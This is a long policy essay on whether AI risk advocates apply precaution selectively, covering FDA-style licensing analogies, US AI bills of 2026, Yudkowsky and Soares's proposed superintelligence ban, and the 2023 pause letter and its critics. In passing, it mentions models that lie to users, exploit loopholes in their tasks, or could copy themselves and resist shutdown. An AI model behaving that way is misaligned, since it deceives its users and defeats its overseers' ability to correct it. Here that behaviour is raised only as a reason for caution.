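Chilson's main example is beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart disease. The FDA first approved one in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. He cites estimates that this and related delays cost thousands of lives a year. He thinks delaying a frontier model could be worse, because a drug treats a particular disease while a model might help doctors read scans, chemists find drugs, and hospitals find holes in their computer security.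 He prefers voluntary testing, shared information about threats, and early access for people who defend computer networks.

The point about general usefulness is a good one, and *b* in the formula should be large for a frontier model. But a system that can do almost anything useful can probably also do many kinds of harm, so *L* grows too. Chilson's comparison of timescales is weaker. He contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months it takes a model to become obsolete, but most of the years spent on a drug go to research and trials, and the reviews Congress is now discussing are often much shorter.

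Advocates of licensing also reply that drugs harm mainly the people who take them, and that a regulator can stop the harm by withdrawing the drug. Patients accept the risk for the sake of their own health, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill bystanders who never agreed to the risk. This difference holds for most drugs, though there are exceptions, such as antibiotics that breed resistant bacteria.

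Releasing today's AI models is less clearly irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes how the government had public access to Anthropic's Fable model revoked in June 2026. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, or one capable enough to copy itself and resist being shut down. The argument from irreversibility therefore justifies strict approval for those models and a more lenient system for the rest, closer to the one Alexander wants for drugs.

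Chilson also warns that start-ups, universities and open-source developers can't afford the lawyers and long delays that big companies can. Many proposals avoid much of this problem by covering only the largest models. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million to train, and would cover an operator that offers such a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such limits protect small developers, but they don't reduce the forgone benefits by much, because the largest models are the most likely to produce new cures.

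### People who accept the risk but oppose the bills

The law professor Peter Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, describes selectivity among critics of AI bills. He says several writers he admires agree that AI could soon kill thousands or millions of people and that targeted laws are needed, yet they oppose each law that anyone proposes. He names Kevin Frazier, who opposed New York's RAISE Act, and Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who objected to SB 1047 and wanted federal law to override all state laws on AI.

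Neither bill required approval. The RAISE Act, in the version Salib discusses, covered developers that spent at least $100 million on training. They would have to publish a safety plan and take appropriate steps against unreasonable risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. Frazier objected that words like "appropriate" were vague and that the state's attorney general had too few resources to enforce the law well. Salib, who is sceptical of most AI regulation, replied that these complaints aren't exactly wrong but would apply to almost any law.

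Comparing AI rules with other areas of law is a useful test for selective precaution. Courts apply vague standards of reasonable care to drivers and surgeons every day, so a critic who accepts those standards but rejects them for AI should explain the difference. But Ball's opposition to two bills does not show that he opposes all of them. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he defends the governor's veto by arguing that the bill was far more sweeping than its supporters admitted and included identity checks on data centre customers. He has also drafted his own statute, which at least shows what kind of law he would accept.

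Salib's more practical objection was that Congress was unlikely to offer anything better, so rejecting state bills meant having no law at all. This is less true now that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Congress also has several serious bills to consider, so critics who said they were waiting for a federal law have specific proposals to support or amend.

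### American proposals in late 2026

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering a system in which companies released models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Other officials quickly distanced themselves from the idea. Trump's executive order of 2 June instead invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, a clause that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) considers the most important in the order.

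In practice, the government began approving models. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared it for a broad launch in July. The left-leaning Center for American Progress regards this as a licensing system in practice, though not in law. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) agrees that it may be an FDA for AI, and complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. A secret standard is a poor form of precaution, because outsiders can't check whether the tests detect any danger that would justify the delay.

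Several proposals in Congress would replace this arrangement with formal rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a fourth. A fifth, covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would license the companies too. The table shows where the proposals stood in early December 2026.

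| Proposal | Stage | What would happen before release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Announced by Senator Adam Schiff | The government must approve each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with supporters in both parties | Government evaluators inside the companies test models, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version, with no Republican formally behind it | Licensed independent bodies check developers, and the government can block dangerous models |
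| American AI Security Act | In committee | The National Security Agency reviews each covered model for 30 days, or 60 if it needs an extension |
| National AI Charter Act | Outline only | Companies need a federal charter, and high-risk systems need approval |

Only some proposals to license AI models resemble FDA drug approval. The American AI Security Act would generally require developers to follow the reviewing agency's recommendations, but they could release a model if the government missed its deadline. Under FDA rules, a drug stays off the market until the agency decides, so patients go without it when the decision is late. Allowing release after a missed deadline removes most of the risk of the endless delay Chilson fears, but an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through by default.

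The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing Carpenter and Ezell's worry about unreleased models, because its evaluators would also test systems before a company used them internally. It would also let regulators limit how fast a company's models improve. But most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim considers far too long.

None of these proposals is law, and the companies' existing promises are mostly voluntary. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is too few to overcome a filibuster without Republican votes, and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry,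 though in September he signed a voluntary safety accord with its leaders that left room for later regulation.

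## Yudkowsky and Soares on AI and other dangerous technologies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on superintelligence rather than licensing, because licensing only makes sense if a regulator can tell safe models from dangerous ones, and they think nobody can yet do this for superintelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, and Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They are a good test of the charge of selective precaution because they are extremely cautious about AI but unusually relaxed about most other technologies.

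### The ban they propose

Yudkowsky and Soares's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on their book's website, would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). That is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Developers planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to report it in advance to a new international agency, which could refuse or pause it. Governments would also have to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) into facilities that inspectors monitor, though the book suggests a limit of eight.

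Better algorithms could let someone build a superintelligence with far fewer chips, so *Article VIII* of the treaty would also restrict research on better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that something would be lost. They would rather set the chip limit too low and hamper some interesting projects than set it too high, which they think would kill everyone.

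Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, develop a similar plan for MIRI, with America and China in charge. The halt would last for decades if necessary. According to MIRI's *Summary*, countries that kept trying to build a superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would forgo useful AI, create some risk of authoritarian abuse, give up America's lead and impose costs on financial markets. They also write that bans are "not usually the best way" to deal with a dangerous technology, and they try to justify making an exception in this case.

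People could keep using the AI they already have, and a two-thirds majority of the agency's council could allow larger training runs for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. But restrictions on chips and training methods would slow narrow AI too, and the general-purpose models that now help scientists look for antibiotics would improve much more slowly. Narrow AI can also be dangerous. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks an AI no better with viral genomes than GPT-4 is with language would threaten civilisation.

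### Their answer about lost cures

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a superintelligence might save patients. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky agrees that it could cure ageing much faster than people could, and says he would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built one. He thinks patients would die because of a delay if a superintelligence were safe, but that one built soon would kill those patients along with everyone else. He recommends gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI instead, and suggests that patients who can't wait could have their brains preserved until medicine can revive them.

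This argument fully answers Andreessen if disaster is nearly certain, but it gets weaker as the risk falls. If a superintelligence had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise cure a dying woman, building it would give her an 80 per cent chance of living. Brain preservation would have to offer better odds to be the better choice for her, and nobody has ever revived a preserved brain. Yudkowsky accepts that his argument is aimed at people who already think a rogue superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

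### The technologies they welcome

In *Are you anti-technology?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they publicly champion nuclear energy, cryonics, human intelligence augmentation and human challenge trials. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Augmentation means making people smarter, for example by changing their genes. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment.

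Yudkowsky and Soares are more willing to accept dangerous technologies than most technology enthusiasts are. They think customers who understand the dangers of a mad invention should be free to risk their own lives on it. They would even applaud the burning of coal in industrial London, although it gave many people lung cancer, because industrialisation left the world better off.

Yudkowsky and Soares say AI differs from other dangerous technologies in the scope of the risk. They distinguish between gambling with your own life, your customers' lives, the lives of bystanders, and the whole species. They add that these differences matter even more when a field is "woefully immature" and the odds are awful.

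The table applies the scope principle to each technology they name.

| Technology | Who bears the risk | Their verdict | Does scope alone support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryonics | Customers | For | Yes |
| Human challenge trials | Volunteers | For | Yes, if the infection can't spread |
| Intelligence augmentation | Volunteers, their children and perhaps everyone | For | Partly |
| Nuclear energy | Bystanders | For | No |
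| Coal in industrial London | Bystanders | For | No |
| Superintelligence | Everyone | Against | Only if extinction is likely enough |

The scope of the danger isn't enough to decide whether nuclear energy is acceptable. Reactors endanger bystanders, which is worse than endangering only customers but not as bad as endangering humanity. To approve of reactors, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to compare them with what would replace them. That comparison is easy, because coal smoke also kills bystanders, as it did in Germany when the reactors closed.

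Reactors might also help more countries build nuclear weapons, which could kill far more people than a reactor accident. In the comments on *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), an essay about his youth, Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear weapons had not struck him as "probable total extinction events". This judgement also helps explain why he would accept military action to enforce the ban. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centre could start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people, but he would expect humanity to survive it.

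Intelligence augmentation fits the principle least well. Adults can volunteer for it but embryos can't, and it could affect everyone if much smarter people built a superintelligence sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that society would have time to notice problems, because genetically enhanced children would take about 20 years to grow up and would still have human motives. That is plausible, but it addresses how likely a disaster is rather than how many people it could affect.

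### An immature field

Scher and colleagues explain why MIRI thinks AI research is so immature. A model's behaviour comes from training, which automatically adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, rather than from code that developers write line by line. Nobody understands those numbers well enough to say why a model made a particular choice, or to give it a chosen goal by editing the numbers. Models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although their developers try to stop them. By comparison, a nuclear engineer can calculate how quickly a reactor core will heat up if its cooling fails.

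Immaturity can't justify a ban by itself, because cryonics is at least as immature and its odds may be just as bad. Yudkowsky and Soares's verdicts are consistent only if immaturity matters more when the danger threatens more people, which seems to be what they mean. Under that rule, volunteers may take even a terrible gamble, a technology that endangers bystanders must offer large enough benefits, and nobody may take a serious gamble with humanity's survival.

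None of their verdicts contradicts this rule. It resembles Taleb's ruin criterion and Alexander's argument about betting, but it more explicitly allows people to risk their own lives.

### Everyone's technology is the exception

Accelerationists can object that people who opposed earlier technologies also thought those technologies were special cases. Yudkowsky's own examples in *Raised in Technophilia* include opponents of smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines.

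The scope principle excludes most of these examples, such as anaesthetics, because hardly anyone claimed they would wipe out humanity. Other predictions that a technology would destroy the world are a fairer comparison, but their record is bad too. Scientific American's *Revisiting Doomsday at the LHC* recalls unfounded fears that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and that the Tevatron, an American particle accelerator, would create a supernova.

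AI differs from these cases in how experts responded. Physicists could check the fears about accelerators against well-tested theories, and they concluded that the danger was negligible. AI researchers have not reached that conclusion about AI. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions rather than calculations, but critics can't dismiss the fear as one that only outsiders hold.

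Yudkowsky's own past is more awkward for him. According to *Raised in Technophilia*, he realised in 1997 or 1998 that molecular nanotechnology, which would build things out of individual molecules, might cause human extinction. He decided that people should develop AI at full speed so that it would arrive first. AI is therefore at least the second technology he has considered an exception, and he wanted to address the danger from the first by speeding up AI, which he now wants to ban.

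Nobody has built the nanotechnology Yudkowsky feared, so events have not proved him wrong about it. His change of mind is also some evidence of good faith. People can invent a feature that excuses the technologies they like, but he applied his to nanotechnology, which his fellow enthusiasts considered easy to manage, and later to AI, which he had hoped to build himself. However, he has reversed his advice so completely that he should expect other people to be wary of his detailed forecasts.

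### How likely extinction has to be

The scale of a possible disaster isn't enough to condemn a technology without some estimate of the odds. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, opened in 2008, people worried that it might create a strangelet, a particle that could destroy the Earth. *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a post on an Oxford philosophy blog, gives the official estimate as about 1 in 50 million. With eight billion people alive, that implies an expected loss of 160 lives. The true risk may have been higher, because the calculation could have been wrong. But if any chance of extinction justified a ban, physicists could never have switched the collider on.

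Yudkowsky and Soares believe a superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone. Far more people agree that there is a 10 per cent risk of this, which Scher and colleagues argue is enough to justify strict precautions. They point out that nuclear regulators and others take such precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

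That comparison is a strong argument for spending a lot of effort on AI safety, but it doesn't show that a ban of several decades is the right precaution. In Bostrom's basic model, a risk that starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year justifies no delay, or about four years if the model uses the actual death rate. Bostrom criticises the ban, but his model would support one lasting decades if he shared Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of the risk and expected slow progress in safety research. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent probably has to weigh future generations as well as people alive today to reach the same conclusion.

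Some critics reject all such numbers. The writer Jason Crawford and Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, debated this in 2024 in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* Crawford belongs to the progress studies movement, which looks at how science and technology improve lives and wants more of both. Collier belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI safety. They agree that estimates of AI doom can look more rigorous than they are. Crawford says his movement would rather give no probability when there are too many unknowns. Collier answers that this amounts to saying nobody can tell whether AI will transform the world soon or leave it much the same for centuries, which she doesn't believe.

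Refusing to give a number doesn't help the accelerationists much either, because a person who thinks nobody can estimate the risk has no basis for calling 10 per cent too high or for saying the risk is small enough to accept.

*The standard case for delaying AI*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the ethical case for delay rather than the odds of catastrophe. It argues that utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total wellbeing, does not favour delay without further assumptions, such as that the AIs we create would have no morally valuable experiences. This is a bigger problem for advocates who rely on the value of future generations than for Yudkowsky and Soares, who can reply that eight billion living people would die.

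### Londoners and coal smoke

Yudkowsky and Soares complain that AI developers never asked patients' families whether they consented to a dangerous experiment. Nobody asked Londoners whether they consented to coal smoke either. If Yudkowsky and Soares approve of burning the coal, they can't hold that endangering people without their consent is always wrong, and they need a rule for when the benefits to some people make up for the harm to others.

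Yudkowsky and Soares don't state a rule for deciding which dangerous technologies to accept, but one from economics would fit. It says a change is worthwhile if the people who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay. Industrialisation probably passes that test over the long run, since later generations became far richer and healthier. Extinction can't pass it, because nobody would be left to give or receive compensation. The rule gives Yudkowsky and Soares a principled reason to approve of coal-powered industrialisation and oppose a superintelligence that they expect to kill everyone.

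The rule is less helpful if extinction is merely possible. An accelerationist could accept a 5 per cent risk because the gains in the other 95 per cent of cases are so large, and Jones's planner sometimes does. To rule this out, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say either that no benefit can justify a 5 per cent risk to the species, or that 5 per cent is far too low an estimate. They mostly argue the second, and the first would be hard to defend if waiting also carried a risk of extinction.

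Yudkowsky and Soares's approval of coal's use in industrialisation also commits them to tolerating AI that does serious but limited harm. If an AI system led to thousands of deaths but raised living standards as much as industrialisation did, it seems they would have to approve of it too. They may be willing to, but many AI ethics critics would not be.

Yudkowsky and Soares also judge coal with hindsight. Londoners in 1800 could not have known how rich their descendants would become, or that carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the whole planet. Coal turned out to affect everyone, although it did not threaten to kill everyone. The scope of a technology can be hard to predict, so applying the principle to a new one always involves some guesswork.

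### How typical they are

Yudkowsky recalls reading a book at the age of nine that defended technology against people who predicted famine and wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence. He grew up suspicious of anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits, because he thought they wanted either applause or a ban. He says he then spent several years as an accelerationist, trying to bring about AI as quickly as possible.

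In 2008, when he already feared AI, Yudkowsky thought this suspicion was largely justified. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in America prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs, and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. A commenter objected that the estimate ignores the useless medicines that nobody tries to sell because a regulator would reject them. Whether or not the estimate is right, Yudkowsky has both attacked the FDA for delay and called for AI to stop.

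His story is good evidence that he doesn't oppose AI out of a dislike of new technology, but it shows little about anyone else. Collier's account covers more people. She estimates that she shared an office with about half of the AI safety community in Berkeley, and she says effective altruists' worries about technology are mostly confined to AI models and gene synthesis. She calls many of them "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists". She also considers America's overregulation of nuclear power a terrible mistake and can easily imagine her own side making a similar one, because people who warn about a real danger can't control how strongly the public reacts.

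Crawford is less convinced. He agrees that society can steer technology towards safer inventions, but he says that few of the many people who praise this idea in the abstract work out what it would mean in a particular field. Without those details, he says, it quickly turns into a general call to slow down. He warns that effective altruists could become "neo-Luddites" in practice, whatever they feel about technology. MIRI's proposed research ban gives his warning some support, because it is meant to stop one kind of AI but would also restrict the design of better chips.

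Other advocates support narrower restrictions. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, the campaign group ControlAI calls for a ban on superintelligence but opposes a domestic data centre ban, which it regards as unilateral disarmament.

Grants are better evidence than opinions because they cost money. In March 2025, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) promised at least $120 million over three years to speed up economic growth and scientific progress. Its *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) blames regulation for artificial scarcity and lists clinical trial rules and energy permits among the things the fund might try to reform. The foundation had already given almost $27 million to housing reform since 2015 and over $20 million to innovation since 2021. Its *Research & Updates* page lists both "Abundance & Growth" and "Potential Risks from Advanced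 AI" as areas of its work.

A major funder of AI safety was therefore also paying for faster progress elsewhere, though the people it funds to work on AI may not share its enthusiasm. Outside donors also provided about half of the $120 million, and funding AI safety research is much less drastic than supporting a ban. Zvi Mowshowitz is a clearer example of one person working on both AI safety and progress elsewhere. He founded Balsa Research, a think tank that, according to 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, looks for ways to fix American policy on shipping, environmental reviews and housing.

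Surveys have covered AI researchers' views on the danger from AI, but nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of AI risk advocates about nuclear reactors, genetically modified crops or drug approval. The best-known examples, including Yudkowsky, Alexander and Mowshowitz, come from the same online community and have written a great deal, so they are easy to quote but may be quite unlike the many people who began campaigning after 2023.

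## The 2023 pause letter and the AI ethics critics

AI ethics critics object to how AI risk advocates treat dangers within AI, so the advocates' support for nuclear reactors and faster drug approval wouldn't reassure them much. The critics made this complaint most forcefully in spring 2023, in reply to an open letter.

### What the letter asked for and what its critics wanted

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". By early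 May, 27,565 people had signed, including Nate Soares and Olle Häggström, but also Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to have only modest economic effects.

The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which warned that large language models absorb prejudices from their training data and produce fluent text without understanding it. Its authors, among them Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation and replied within days through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. DAIR (2023) complained that the letter addressed none of the harm AI companies were already doing. It said the companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data on a massive scale, their products were filling the world with synthetic media that repeat old prejudices, and a few people were gaining power at everyone else's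 expense.

The authors regard the letter's "powerful digital minds" as imaginary. They attribute the fear of such minds to what they call the dangerous ideology of longtermism, a moral view that gives great weight to people in the distant future. They also object to a footnote in the letter that lists eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, because eugenics has already done real harm since the 19th century.

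Their complaint that the letter addressed no ongoing harms is a little unfair. The letter asks whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, and it calls for liability when AI causes harm. But it treats propaganda and job losses as choices still to come, and it doesn't mention the exploited workers or the data.

The two sides also wanted some of the same things.

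| Issue | The pause letter | The "Stochastic Parrots" authors |
|---|---|---|
| Training more powerful models | Stop for at least six months | No pause, but regulation that stops profit alone from deciding what companies build |
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | People should always know when they are seeing it |
| Openness | Outside audits, and regulators who track the largest systems | Companies disclose their training data and model designs |
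| Responsibility | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders answer for what their products produce |
| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not academics who depend on industry money either; the people most affected need a say |

The critics' case combines four claims that need different evidence:

- Present harms are documented and future ones are not.
- Present harms have to meet a higher standard of proof.
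- Talk of extinction serves AI companies.
- The people whom AI harms now have less power to be heard.

### Documented and speculative harms

According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 researchers, executives and others, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They reasoned that most of the signers must have thought runaway AI was some way off, because anyone who expected it from the next generation of models would have to call for closing the data centres. They argued that existing systems were already doing harm,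 which governments could reduce without waiting for a scientific advance. They also asked why anyone should trust a society to handle future AI if it won't do the hard work of handling today's.

A danger's urgency depends partly on how long the precautions take. If an international inspection system would take ten years to negotiate, a danger ten years away is already urgent. Some people do accept the conclusion that Lazar and colleagues thought most signers would avoid. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want governments to stop frontier training altogether. But Lazar and colleagues don't apply precaution selectively themselves. They endorse the precautionary principle for risks that have not yet materialised, and object only to letting extinction dominate the discussion.

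Present harms are better documented than extinction, which nobody can document in advance, but the word "documented" often overstates the evidence. It is used for anything from a fake nude photograph of a particular schoolgirl to a prediction about the labour market. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, divides the risks into "observable" ones, such as bias and lost jobs, and "speculative" ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. Yet his figure for the current impact on jobs, more than 300 million "at risk", is a forecast. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* lists environmental damage among AI's present harms, but acknowledges that nobody can be sure how large it is because the necessary data aren't public.

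### The standard of proof

Fake images are the clearest case. In December 2017 the news site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" was using AI to put actresses' faces into pornographic videos. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 per cent were pornography made without the consent of the person shown. Virginia and California passed laws that year. The first federal law against publishing such images, the Take It Down Act, came in May 2025, more than seven years after Motherboard's report, and it gave websites another year to set up a system for removing them on request.

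It's hard to blame such a long wait on a high standard of proof, because hardly anyone denied that the videos existed or that they hurt people. The main objections concerned free speech and how much websites should have to remove.

Lawmakers were no quicker to act on the speculative danger than on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, which was about catastrophes. The state's first safety law for frontier developers came a year later, 11 years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The critics have a better case about attention from heads of government. Britain held an international summit on AI safety only eight months after the pause letter, and victims of deepfakes never got anything comparable.

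The demand for strict proof of present harm comes mostly from companies. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) quotes a technology executive who wanted no regulation until there was "meaningful harm that is actually happening, not imaginary scenarios". *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that experts for Meta and YouTube told a court in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. When companies also withhold the relevant data, as they do with environmental costs, the people who have to prove harm can't do so.

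The pause letter is itself inconsistent. It asks for proof beyond reasonable doubt that future systems are safe, yet the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says the pause would not affect products already on the market. A company that sold a biased hiring tool could have kept selling it without proving it was safe. DAIR would place the burden of proof on every company that builds or deploys a generative system, which is more even-handed and closer to the Wingspread rule. The letter also has weak legal authority for its standard. It cites a principle, adopted by many governments, that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", which is much easier to meet than "beyond a reasonable doubt".

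Huw Price, who signed the letter, argues for a lower bar for bigger dangers, a principle he calls "big bang, low bar". This is a reason to treat the two kinds of danger differently. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many patients as possible heart attack cases, although most turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack is far worse than a false alarm.

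His other example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Six months before its last launch, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that the rubber seals could fail. On a freezing night in January 1986, they argued for hours that it was too dangerous to launch. A NASA manager asked whether he was supposed to wait until April, and the company overruled its engineers. The seven people on board died the next day. NASA had in effect asked the engineers to prove that the shuttle would fail, when it should have asked for proof that it wouldn't. Price acknowledges that the engineers' authority was clearer than any AI researcher's, because they had designed the part they expected to fail.

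The emergency room comparison also shows that the principle leaves much undecided. Doctors respond to chest pain with a quick test and don't operate until they know more. Similarly, a low bar for taking extinction seriously justifies research and monitoring on thin evidence, but a long halt to AI development needs a stronger case. Emergency room doctors also still set broken arms, so the principle doesn't justify neglecting documented harms.

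### Whether extinction talk serves companies

Price is particularly hard on *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. He thinks its editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the fears of leading AI scientists so confidently. But the editorial is also about the effects of the warnings, which can do harm even if they are correct. It argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

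Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with powerful AI. OpenAI then did more than any other company to start the current AI race.

Kayser-Bril goes further and accuses AI executives of exaggerating the danger of their own products, which he writes that even the nuclear industry never tried. He contrasts them with the American tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research whenever scientists found that smoking was harmful, a strategy that many industries have copied. He thinks the exaggeration made present harms look small while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a broad law on AI, and let the companies claim that only they could control what they had built. He points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed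 it. Musk, for example, signed the letter in the same month that he registered an AI company of his own.

Kayser-Bril cites Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as evidence that the strategy worked. In September 2023 she repeated the extinction warning and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in America. He says she later pushed to water down much of the AI Act. He also says that "AI risks" used to mean proven ones, and that an American government document from 2016 never mentions societal collapse. But the White House's main report on AI that year did discuss fears of superintelligence, and concluded that they should have little influence on current policy.

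Several other facts fit Kayser-Bril's account badly. The institute's staff wrote the pause letter with researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and the institute does not list the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the prominent signers. When California proposed a law based on fears of catastrophe, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. This suggests that extinction talk is a risky way to keep regulators away, but it doesn't refute Kayser-Bril, because a company that used those fears only to avoid regulation would still oppose such a law. He concedes that the executives probably never agreed on a plan and simply saw that the story was useful.

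Even if extinction talk is useful to companies, that has no bearing on whether the danger is real. That usefulness is a good reason to discount what Altman says about extinction, but not what Bengio says.

Swoboda and colleagues examine the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from AI's present harms. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral. As they reconstruct the argument, extinction talk distracts people from present harms through four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. They ask whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

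- Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT explains the increase better than fear does, and some of the money could go towards reducing present harms.
- Executives are prominent because they are rich and powerful. Their counterparts in tobacco and energy dominated debates too, usually by playing risks down.
- Companies worry about present harms that could damage their brands. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline.
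- Politicians have legislated for the present, as California's deepfake laws show.

They conclude that the hypothesis is largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from a training dataset may do nothing to stop a system from escaping human control.

They are most convincing on legislation. The Google example shows only that one company reacted to one embarrassment. They also require proof that extinction talk causes the distraction, a standard that no documented history of lobbying could easily meet. A critic might fairly call this another case of asking for more proof of a present harm than of a future one. Researchers have since tested some of the causal claims in several experiments on whether extinction warnings change what people worry about.

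### Who gets heard

The *Nature* editorial also criticized the debate for leaving out many communities. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told the journal that open letters by industry leaders limit who counts as an expert. DAIR's list of people who should have a say includes migrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering AI systems' outputs.

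The complaint is well founded for the pause letter, because none of the groups the institute says it consulted represents such people. Some of the researchers who study these harms have also suffered professionally. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's team on AI ethics until the company forced Gebru out in December 2020, during a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and dismissed Mitchell two months later. (Google says that Gebru resigned and that Mitchell broke its rules.) Mitchell told Reuters in 2023 that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

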